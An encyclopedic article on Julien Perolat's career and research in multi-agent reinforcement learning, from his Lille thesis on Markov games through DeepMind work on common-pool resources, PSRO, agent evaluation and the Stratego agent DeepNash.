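# Julien Perolat: career and research in multi-agent learning

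## Doctoral research on Markov games at Lille, up to 2017

Julien Perolat (also spelled Pérolat) is a French machine-learning researcher who studies how several learning agents behave when they share an environment. He received his doctorate at Lille in December 2017. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he was a lead author of DeepNash, an agent that plays the board game Stratego. He left DeepMind to co-found the Paris company H, which he quit in August 2024.

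Perolat wrote his thesis, *Apprentissage par Renforcement* (2017), in the SequeL (Sequential Learning) team at the Université de Lille 1. The text is in English, despite the French title. His supervisor, Olivier Pietquin, had joined DeepMind in 2016, according to Earth Species Project's staff biography *Olivier Pietquin*. Perolat defended the thesis on 18 December 2017 before a jury that included Karl Tuyls, Doina Precup, Bruno Scherrer and Bilal Piot. Scherrer, Piot and Tuyls had all written papers with him, including two from 2017 with Tuyls, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Perolat, Julien*.

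### From one agent to a Markov game

Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. With a single agent, the usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, or its strategy in game theory, and usually gives a probability for each action in each state. Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. A reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its size at γ = 0.99, but for almost nothing at γ = 0.9. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

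A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends a Markov decision process to several agents, whose joint action determines the rewards and the next situation. The formal change is small, and Lagoudakis and Parr note in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2002) that a two-player game in which the opponent has only one available action is a Markov decision process.

In a game, unlike in a single-agent problem, an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A related measure, exploitability, is how much opponents could gain by responding optimally to a given policy, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

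The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on the rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium has the same value. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, and different equilibria may have quite different payoffs. General-sum games include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

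Computing an equilibrium directly requires knowing the rules of the game, meaning its rewards and transition probabilities. Perolat's thesis mostly assumes that these are unknown and works in the batch setting, where the learner gets a fixed record of past play. Each entry holds a state, the actions the players took, the rewards they received and the state that followed. The learner cannot play new games, which rules out self-play, the method of training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. The record may also contain few or no examples of the moves that an equilibrium calls for. All players see the full state, unlike in games of imperfect information, where something that matters, such as the opponent's pieces, is hidden.

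### Dynamic programming with errors

Perolat's first approach was to adapt dynamic programming, the classical way to solve a Markov decision process, which improves a guess at the value of every state over and over. For a zero-sum game the improvement step is the minimax Bellman operator T. Given a guess v, it produces a new guess:

(Tv)(s) = max over μ, min over ν, of E[ r(s, a, b) + γ v(s′) ]

Here μ is the maximising player's probability distribution over actions a in state s, ν is the minimising player's distribution over actions b, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. For each state, the algorithm builds a table with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. Each cell holds the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of future value. The table is a one-shot game that linear programming can solve, and the value of that game becomes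 the new value of the state. Each application of T shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so repeating it leads to the true value v\*, the only function that T leaves unchanged. The players have to randomise because they move simultaneously. If they took turns, a maximum or minimum would replace the linear program.

With recorded data and many states, no step is exact. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, worked out how the errors pile up. Let ε be the largest error in estimating values at any iteration, and ε′ the largest error in solving the one-shot games. After many iterations, the maximising player's policy, against an opponent who responds optimally, falls short of v\* by at most

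(2γε + ε′) / (1 − γ)²

The bound is 180ε + 100ε′ at γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε + 10,000ε′ at γ = 0.99. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, all values at γ = 0.99 lie between −100 and 100, so the bound excludes nothing unless the estimation error is below about 0.01.

Stephen Patek had already derived this worst-case formula for policy iteration in 1997. Perolat and colleagues added a version for errors averaged over states, covering three standard algorithms in one analysis. This version is useful because the regression methods used for estimation have guarantees on their average error, not their worst-case error. But the new bound also has an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient, which grows when the players can reach states that are rare in the data.

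The same paper extends Fitted-Q, a well-known batch method for single agents, to two players. The resulting algorithm, AGPI-Q, alternates between solving the one-shot games to find the maximising player's policy and running m rounds of regression to estimate how well the opponent's best response does against that policy.

The test was Alesia, a betting game that recurs through the thesis. A token starts in the middle of a row of five boxes, and each player has a budget, 20 units in the experiment. Each turn, both players bet at the same time and lose what they bet. They must bet at least one unit while they have any left. The token moves one box towards the higher bidder's goal, or stays where it is if they tie, and a player wins by pushing it off the board. Anyone who bets predictably loses to an opponent who bets one unit more, so good play has to be random.

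Alesia at this size has 2,205 positions and about 222,600 combinations of a position with a pair of legal bets. The largest data set held 10,000 randomly drawn transitions, under 5% of those combinations, and regression trees estimated the rest. Because the game is small enough to solve exactly, Perolat and colleagues could compare the learned values with the true ones. As the theory predicted, more rounds of regression per iteration made the error fall faster at the start but left a larger error at the end, so they suggested starting with many rounds and reducing the number. The learned values had the right overall shape but were inaccurate in places. The game's outcomes run from −1 to 1, and the colour scales of the paper's error maps reach between 0.64 and 0.8.

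The paper's conclusion identifies sensitivity to γ as the critical weakness and proposes a remedy from single-agent theory, which is to allow policies that vary over time instead of requiring stationary ones, which depend only on the current state. Scherrer and Lesner had shown in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that such policies can reduce the error bound from 2γε/(1−γ)² to 2γε/(1−γ), or from 19,800ε to 198ε at γ = 0.99.

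The method keeps the last m policies that the algorithm produced and plays them in a loop, newest first. Each new policy is a good choice if later play earns the values estimated just before it. This is roughly true when the earlier policies follow it, but not when the newest policy is played forever. For value iteration, the loop multiplies the error bound by (1−γ)/(1−γᵐ), according to *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Ten stored policies would cut 19,800ε to about 2,070ε, and a hundred would cut it to about 310ε.

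Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies...*, extended several such algorithms and their guarantees to zero-sum games. They tested them on Garnets, which are randomly generated games, and the non-stationary versions beat the stationary ones. The experiments also showed that the bounds are a poor basis for choosing an algorithm. Performance depended mostly on the source of the error. Even where their theoretical constants were better, algorithms that had to estimate a best response did worse than those whose error came from regression.

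This approach was harder to extend to general-sum games. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman had constructed games in which the existing variants of value iteration cannot find a stationary equilibrium. In some of those games, value iteration does find a cyclic equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a list of policies. Perolat's non-stationary strategies are also lists of policies, and he shows in his thesis that they can work here too, but he describes the resulting guarantees as "very loose" compared with those for single agents or zero-sum games.

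### The Bellman residual as a loss function

The thesis then turns to a different method, minimising the Bellman residual, which is the difference Tv − v. Since v\* is the only function that T leaves unchanged, the residual is zero only at v\*, so a learner can use its size as a loss.

Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, showed that some well-known algorithms were already doing this. Solving the one-shot games for a guess v gives a policy for each player. With both policies held fixed, the residual is a linear function of v. Newton's method replaces a function with its linear approximation and moves to the point where that approximation is zero. Here that point is the value of the two fixed policies played forever. A Newton step is therefore a step of policy iteration, in which an algorithm evaluates the current policies and then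 improves them.

With approximate values, the algorithm that Newton's method gives depends on which residual the learner minimises. Using the residual itself gives Bellman Residual Minimizing Policy Iteration. If the learner first projects the residual onto the functions that its approximation can represent, the result is Least Squares Policy Iteration (LSPI), a standard batch algorithm.

The connection to Newton's method, which can overshoot, explains why LSPI can oscillate between policies without settling on any, a known fault. Pérolat and colleagues replaced the full Newton step with quasi-Newton steps, the "softening" of the title, which made the algorithms more stable.

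A 1991 algorithm by Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski also stabilized the Newton step by adjusting its length, and it came with a proof of convergence. Perolat and colleagues found a gap in that proof. In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023), Winnicki and Srikant explain that the proof needs a smooth residual norm, but the norm is not smooth in general. Perolat's group still supposed that the algorithm worked, but *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) shows that it can stop at an arbitrarily bad policy, and offers a modified method that provably converges.

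The residual approach had a further attraction, which was that it extended to general-sum games with any number of players. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, made the extension; Piot and Pietquin already listed DeepMind beside Lille as their affiliation. In general-sum games a value function alone does not determine the equilibrium policies, so the learner has to search over values and policies together. For each player i, with value estimate vᵢ, it minimises two residuals:

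- the gap between vᵢ and what one step of the player's best response to the others would give;
- the gap between vᵢ and what one step of the player's current policy would give.

If both gaps are zero, the current policy earns as much as the best response. When this holds for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Real data never bring the gaps to zero, so the paper needs a notion of "nearly". The usual one is the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε in any state. Pérolat and colleagues define a weak ε-Nash equilibrium, in which the gain is at most ε on a suitable average over states and players. It is easier to guarantee from samples, but it permits a large gain in a state that carries little weight. Their theorem bounds this average gain. If F is the weighted sum of all the squared residuals and C the concentrability coefficient, the gain is at most

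√(2C) × √F / (1 − γ)

The new bound has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), so it looks much better than the earlier one. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because F measures how well the whole optimisation succeeded, not the error of a single step. F is also not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck before F is small.

To minimise it, the team built NashNetwork, which gives each player two small neural networks. One estimates the value of actions and the other outputs the policy. Only the policy network is used after training. The team tested NashNetwork on Garnets with 100 states, 5 actions and one, two or five players, at γ = 0.9. Each player had a randomly chosen target state and earned more the closer the game came to it, so some players had common interests and others had opposing ones. After training on 2,500 recorded transitions per game, players could have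 raised their rewards by no more than 8% on average by switching to a best response. The learned policies were no worse with five players than with two.

These were easy conditions, chosen for reasons given in the paper. Players took turns because, with simultaneous moves, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Transitions were deterministic because random ones bias the loss. The squared residual from a single sample includes the randomness of the next state, so the learner minimises that as well. Results on random transitions were less conclusive. The networks also overfitted and needed a lot of data. The method gives no control over which equilibrium it finds, a drawback when some equilibria are much better for everyone than others.

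### Learning while playing

In the last part of the thesis, the agents learn as they play instead of from recorded data. The method builds on fictitious play, an old procedure in which each player responds optimally to the average of what the others have done so far. The original version requires every player to know the others' strategies. *Actor-Critic Fictitious Play in Simultaneous Move Multistage Games* (Perolat, Piot and Pietquin, 2018) introduced an actor-critic design that works without access to the other players' strategies or rewards. Each agent has a critic, which estimates from the agent's own rewards how good its actions are, and an actor, which gradually shifts the policy towards the actions the critic rates highest.

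Perolat and his co-authors proved that the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in cooperative games. The proof does not cover the mixed cases between them, such as social dilemmas. It also applies only to multistage games, which *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2022) describes as games where each state can occur only once per repetition. The proof relies heavily on this restriction. In a game without loops, the final stage is a one-shot game that the agents can learn without considering anything later. Once its values settle, the stage before it also has nearly fixed payoffs, and so on back to the start.

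Alesia fits this description because betting uses up the players' budgets, so no position with money still in play can recur. Perolat and colleagues ran the algorithm on it both with a separate entry for every state and with function approximation. Perolat reports in his thesis that the algorithm converged in both cases, although the proof does not apply to function approximation.

Other researchers have since lifted the restriction on loops. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) credits Sayin and colleagues with a 2021 method that converges in zero-sum stochastic games, where states may recur, with agents learning independently from their own payoffs. In 2023, Chen and colleagues introduced an actor-critic method for the same class of games, with a guarantee that holds after a finite number of steps.

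## First DeepMind papers: shared resources, self-play and evaluation, 2017–2019

Perolat joined DeepMind before he had finished his doctorate, probably between March and July 2017, judging by the affiliations on his papers. In March his NashNetwork paper still listed only Lille as his affiliation. By July he had a Google e-mail address and a DeepMind affiliation in London. The papers give no job titles, so it is unclear whether he started as an intern or as a permanent employee. Two of his DeepMind papers appeared at the NIPS machine-learning conference of 4–9 December 2017, which ended nine days before his thesis defence.

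Perolat's subject changed when he moved to DeepMind. His thesis was about designing algorithms that find an equilibrium, while the first of the two conference papers is about what happens when agents learn side by side, with no guarantee that they will reach one.

### The commons game

Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and that whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Each user keeps the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm from depletion, so standard game theory predicts overuse, the "tragedy of the commons". Real communities and people in laboratories often avoid it. When Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom had volunteers play a real-time harvesting game, the players often divided the ground into territories.

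*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo et al., 2017) used learning agents to generate predictions for games too complex for the usual game-theoretic tools. A footnote credits Perolat and Joel Leibo with equal contributions. Leibo had already led a 2017 study of learning agents in two-player social dilemmas, and the new paper extended the approach to larger groups.

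The agents move around a grid and collect apples, worth one point each. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the world resets. An agent can also fire a "time-out beam", five squares wide, which removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing has no direct effect on points, but it takes a little of the shooter's harvesting time.

Apples grow back only near other apples:

| Apples within two squares of an empty site | Chance of regrowth per step |
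|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

In an isolated patch of five sites arranged in a plus sign, every site is within two squares of all the others. If an agent always leaves three apples, the two empty sites each have a 5% chance of regrowing per step, so the patch yields about one apple every ten steps, or 100 in an episode. If the agent leaves only two, the three empty sites each have a 1% chance, and the yield drops to about 30. An agent that takes all five gets five apples, and the patch stays bare until the reset.

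An agent alone on this patch should hold back. The agents discount future rewards at γ = 0.99, so a steady flow of one apple every ten steps has a present value of about 10 points, while grabbing the last three apples is worth just under 3. But if four agents share the flow equally, each share is worth only 2.5, so grabbing the last three yields more. An agent that holds back also cannot be sure that the others will.

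Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network, an algorithm DeepMind researchers had developed for single agents. A small neural network takes in the agent's current view, which covers 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and estimates the future reward from each of eight actions. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random actions that falls from 100% to 10% during training. The loss is a Bellman residual, as in part of Perolat's thesis, but here each agent treats the others as part of the environment. Because the other agents' behavior keeps changing, the convergence theory for single agents does not apply.

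An agent's own score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four social measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all agents together collect per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if everyone collects the same amount. If one agent out of twelve collects everything, it is 1/12.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest gives about 500 in a 1,000-step episode, and an early rush gives less.
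- Peace is the average number of agents in play and not in time-out. Each full time-out lowers it by 0.025.

On a large open map, training went through three phases. The paper calls the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, "naïvety". The agents wandered and collected apples as they came across them, and apples stayed plentiful. Tagging brought no benefit, so the agents soon stopped doing it and the peace metric rose.

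The agents then became so good at harvesting that, in the "tragedy" phase from about episode 900 to 1,500, they stripped the map of apples by about step 500. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they were acting at random.

During the recovery, called "maturity", agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, because several agents were in time-out at any moment, leaving fewer to harvest and giving the apples time to regrow. When the team disabled the tagging beam, the final level of sustainability was considerably lower.

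The team measured average returns for different mixes of taggers and non-taggers late in training. Tagging brought higher returns whatever the others did, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag, even though average returns were highest with seven non-taggers in the group.

### Territory and inequality

In economics, private ownership is a classic remedy for overuse, because an owner who depletes a resource bears the whole loss. The simulation partly supports this argument, since an agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal, sustainable way to harvest.

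To see whether something like ownership could emerge in a group, the team gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to occupy a territory and drive the others out. It covered less of the map than the others but collected more apples, and it generally kept the stock in its territory healthy. The other eleven usually depleted the rest of the map, so most of the group still experienced a tragedy of the commons.

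In a further experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the team varied the walls. Three maps had identical apples. One had a single entrance to each region, another had two extra entrances per region, and the third had no interior walls. Inequality was greater where regions were easier to defend. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the rewards for a long time, but its advantage eventually faded. On a fourth map, where one walled region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples, the other agents never caught up. Early learners gained no lasting advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no interior walls.

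Perolat and colleagues are cautious about applying this to people, concluding only that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough for sustainable use. They also list things their agents cannot do, such as bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials. These are central to most accounts of how human communities manage a commons.

Other features of the design further limit the comparison. Every agent sees itself as blue and all others as red, so it cannot tell a habitual aggressor from a peaceful neighbour. Its network also has no memory of earlier encounters, which rules out reputation and targeted retaliation. One of the NIPS reviewers (2017) suggested testing whether agents that could recognise taggers would form alliances or avoid them. The agents also went through hundreds of collapses before they recovered, and the world reset with a full stock of apples each time, whereas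 a fishing community may get no second chance after a collapse. The study is good evidence that exclusion and inequality can arise without anyone planning them, but it provides little evidence about how people would escape a tragedy of the commons, or how quickly.

Later work added some of the social mechanisms that the commons study lacked. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), which cites that study, examines how learning agents come to enforce and obey rules. As the title indicates, the agents learned this more reliably when some of the rules were "silly", meaning that they served no purpose. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to shared resources in networked control systems.

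### Policy-space response oracles

Agents that learn side by side also adapt too closely to the particular partners they trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. In a laser-tag game, the mismatched pairs scored 34.2% less than the original pairs on the smallest map and 71.7% less on the largest. In an apple-gathering game, which needs no coordination, they scored only 0.3% less.

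Their remedy, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a set containing one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is the choice of a whole policy. Compute a probability distribution over each player's policies. This distribution is the player's meta-strategy.
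4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn afresh in every episode from the other players' meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing table entries, and return to step 3.

In step 4, the opponents' policies stay fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent task and can use any reinforcement learning algorithm.

In rock-paper-scissors, the loop can start with rock as the only policy and use a Nash equilibrium as the meta-strategy. The best response to rock is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, and no further policy can gain anything. This is the worst case, because the algorithm has to add every strategy in the game before it finishes.

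The rule chosen in step 3 determines which algorithm results. Using a Nash equilibrium gives the older "double oracle" algorithm. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, which Perolat had used in his thesis, and putting full weight on the opponent's current, still-learning policy gives independent learning. Lanctot and colleagues wanted policies that would cope with a wide range of opponents, so they tried rules that give every policy in the mixture at least a small probability.

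With ten policies per player, the payoff table covers 100 combinations for two players and 100,000 for five. The team therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and doesn't need the full table. In laser tag, this version cut the loss from mismatched partners to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. Pairs that had trained together scored slightly lower with it than with independent learning, at 28.20 against 30.44 on the smallest map.

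In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, PSRO and its parallel version improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, an existing method, and won more against fixed opponents. But neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability, meaning it came closer to an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because it can learn a separate mixture of actions for each situation, whereas PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of a game and uses it throughout.

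The table in step 2 comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method more than twenty years old that builds a model of a game by simulating it (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*). In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) showed that if no entry in such a table is off by more than ε, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game no player can gain more than 2ε by switching policies in the true game. The bound is 2ε because the player's present payoff may be up to ε lower than the table shows, and the alternative's payoff up to ε higher. The guarantee covers only the policies in the table, so a policy that nobody has trained yet could still gain far more.

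Perolat is sixth of eight authors on the PSRO paper, whose first author is Marc Lanctot. The paper does not specify Perolat's contribution. He is second, after Karl Tuyls, on the 2018 paper and on the related *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2018), which shows how to analyse a game between two different roles as two simpler symmetric games. Lanctot and Leibo co-authored both. With five others, Perolat and Lanctot also co-authored *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018), on learning in games of imperfect information. It connects standard reinforcement learning updates with regret minimisation, a family of methods common in poker research.

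PSRO became a research area of its own, large enough for a survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024). Researchers are still extending it, for example by using language models to generate the new policies in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026).

### Ranking agents when there is no best one

Tuyls and Perolat's 2018 paper also compared three Go programs and found that none was clearly the best, since each usually beat one of the others and lost to the other. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, but Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games.

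The usual rating system, Elo, cannot represent such a cycle. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A lead of 400 points, for example, means a 91% chance of winning. If A is rated above B, and B above C, A must be the favourite against C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found that Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three Go match-ups. In one, Elo gave the policy-network version a 59% chance against the version that usually beat it.

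They proposed two remedies, for two different purposes. The first, multidimensional Elo, is for predicting results. It keeps the rating r and, in its simplest form, gives each player two more numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds that player i beats player j are then

rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, as it must, but it does not require the players to be ranked in a single order. With this term, the system predicted the right favourite in all three match-ups and gave Zen a 55% chance of beating the value-network version.

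The second remedy, Nash averaging, is for ranking. It addresses a further flaw in Elo and plain averages, which anyone can distort by adding copies of an agent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. In log-odds, each win counts as +4.6 and each loss as −4.6, so all three agents average zero. Entering C twice changes nobody's play, but B's average rises to +1.15 because it has an extra opponent it can beat, and A's falls to −1.15 because it has an extra opponent it loses to.

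Nash averaging replaces the plain average with a game between two imaginary players. Each chooses a probability distribution over the agents, a kind of team, and tries to beat the other's team. At equilibrium, neither team can do better than even. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the unique one that spreads probability most evenly. An agent's score is its average log-odds against that team. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one third, and the two copies of C share the remaining third. Every agent scores zero, with or without the copy, so the method ranks no agent in a perfect cycle above the others. If the agents have a clear order, all the weight goes to the strongest, and the others' scores show how they do against it.

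The same idea works for agents and tasks, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The human baseline tied for first place, and they concluded that AI had not yet surpassed humans on this benchmark as a whole. The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all agents with any weight at an equilibrium must share the top score. But the data did show that the human belonged in that group, because some of the games still favoured human skills.

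Nash averaging can also be unstable, as the paper shows with a three-agent example. When one agent's small advantage grows past a threshold, another agent's score drops suddenly from 0 to −1.5. Two nearly identical sets of results can therefore produce quite different rankings. The rankings also depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, and users can't choose the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to care about some tasks more than others. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate payoff table and equilibrium for each context instead of relying on a single overall ranking.

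*Re-evaluating Evaluation* has four authors, with David Balduzzi first and Perolat third. The last is Thore Graepel, who had helped create TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo, and was also the last author of the commons and PSRO papers. In 2019 Perolat was a middle author on two papers that continued this line of work, according to ML Anthology. Balduzzi led *Open-Ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games*, and Mark Rowland led *Multiagent Evaluation Under Incomplete Information*.

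## Equilibrium learning for Stratego and very large populations, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022 Perolat returned to the aim of his thesis, computing equilibria, but in games far larger than Alesia. He did much of this work with Karl Tuyls, a member of his thesis jury and co-author of his papers on evaluation. Tuyls was the last author of the theoretical paper that began this work, co-wrote a study of very large populations and co-led DeepNash, the Stratego program. By March 2021 Perolat's papers listed his affiliation as DeepMind Paris.

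### Learning in circles

The obstacle appears even in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. Player A wins a point from player B if the coins match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by the replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory. An action becomes more likely when it earns more than the player's current average, and less likely when it earns less. If A starts at 80% heads and B at 50%, B gains by moving towards tails. Once B shows tails more often than heads, A gains by moving towards tails too, and so on:

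| Stage | A shows heads | B shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| Quarter of the way round | 50% | 20% |
| Halfway | 20% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% |
| Back at the start | 80% | 50% |

If p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, the product p(1−p)q(1−q) stays at 0.04 throughout. At the equilibrium it is 0.0625, so the players never get there. Instead, the system keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, a behaviour called Poincaré recurrence.

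Averaged over a full cycle, each player chooses heads 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play and many other older algorithms rely on such averages, but averages are awkward with neural networks. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the DeepNash paper, that the learner must either store all its past policies or train a network to approximate their average, which introduces errors. It would be simpler if the latest policy were close to an equilibrium.

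### Changing the reward

In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Perolat, Munos and colleagues extended the recurrence result from one-shot games to two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. They also proposed changing the rewards to make learning converge. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021.

Each player i gets a reference policy ρᵢ, which gives every action some probability. If player i follows policy πᵢ and plays action aᵢ, while opponent j follows πⱼ and plays aⱼ, the new reward is

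rᵢ − η log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ) + η log( πⱼ(aⱼ) / ρⱼ(aⱼ) )

Here rᵢ is the original reward, and the positive number η sets the strength of the change. The first logarithm penalises a player for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. With η = 0.2 and a reference of 50% heads, a player who shows heads 90% of the time loses about 0.12 points each time they show heads and gains about 0.32 each time they show tails. The other logarithm applies the same amounts to the opponent with the sign reversed, which keeps the game zero-sum.

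In the original game, the players' movements towards and away from the equilibrium cancel out, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The penalty adds a pull that doesn't cancel, like friction on a pendulum. Perolat and his co-authors proved convergence with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the resting point that can only fall during learning. In a one-shot game this distance, H, shrinks at a rate of at least ηH, so with η = 0.2 it falls by at least 63% every five units of time.

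Learning settles at an equilibrium of the changed game, which may be far from an equilibrium of the original. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using η = 0.2 and a reference policy of 99.9% heads for both players. Learning settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. The remedy is to repeat the process with this result as the new reference policy. Solving the same equations gives about 47% and 39% heads in the next round, and about 48% and 50% in the round after that.

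Repeating the step works because an equilibrium policy of the original game earns at least the game's value against any opponent, including the policies at the new resting point. Together with the formula for the resting point, this implies that each round brings the reference policies closer to the equilibrium by at least the distance between the old and new references. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Progress can stop only when the old and new references coincide. Both logarithms are then zero, so the penalty vanishes and the players are at an equilibrium of the original game.

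A large η makes each round converge quickly and stably but keeps its result close to the old reference, so more rounds are necessary. The 2020 version of the proof covers only interior equilibria, in which every action has a positive probability. Few large games have such equilibria, since good players never make certain moves.

### From the theory to DeepNash

Stratego was a hard test for the method. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Most pieces have a rank, and when two pieces meet, the higher rank wins. Players can see where the opposing pieces are, but they usually learn what a piece is only when it meets one of their own.

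In Stratego, each side can arrange its pieces in about 10^33 ways, so there are about 10^66 starting positions. The game tree has about 10^535 nodes, compared with 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Poker programs search ahead by considering every hand an opponent might hold, of which there are 1,326 in Texas hold'em. Considering all 10^33 Stratego arrangements this way is impossible. The team also could not train a network to minimise exploitability, because that would require repeatedly computing a best response, which is also infeasible.

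Instead, DeepNash uses Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the 2020 method adapted to a neural network. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards, using the current reference policy.
2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policy roughly settles.
3. Make that policy the new reference.

Perolat, Bart De Vylder and Tuyls led the team, according to the Physics Today article *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. The paper, published in *Science* in December 2022, has 34 authors and lists these three as shared lead authors.

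The network's input is a stack of 82 ten-by-ten grids showing DeepNash's own pieces, what each opposing piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. One part of the network estimates the chance of winning. Three others place the pieces at the start, choose which piece to move and choose where to move it. During training, η was 0.2 and a round lasted 10,000 learning steps at first and 100,000 later. Over the first half of each round, the new penalty gradually replaced the old one. Training used 768 games per step for up to 7.21 million steps, or about 5.5 billion games. It ran on 1,024 nodes of TPUs, Google's AI chips, with 768 nodes updating the network and 256 playing the games.

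A network of this kind gives every legal move some probability, even a terrible one. A blunder with a one-in-a-thousand chance per turn has a 39% chance of happening at least once in 500 turns, and an opponent can shuffle pieces back and forth while waiting for it. The team removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities to a coarse scale, both in the last phase of training and in play.

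The team also added some rules by hand. One is based on the assumption that a Spy would always attack a known Marshal, the only piece of rank 10, so a piece that passes up the chance is not the Spy. Another rule, which affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the matches against people, looks two steps ahead and discards moves that seem clearly bad even under favourable assumptions. DeepNash learned without search or records of human games, but its final version used some lookahead and human expertise. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and three-time Stratego world champion, had helped the team find weaknesses since June 2021.

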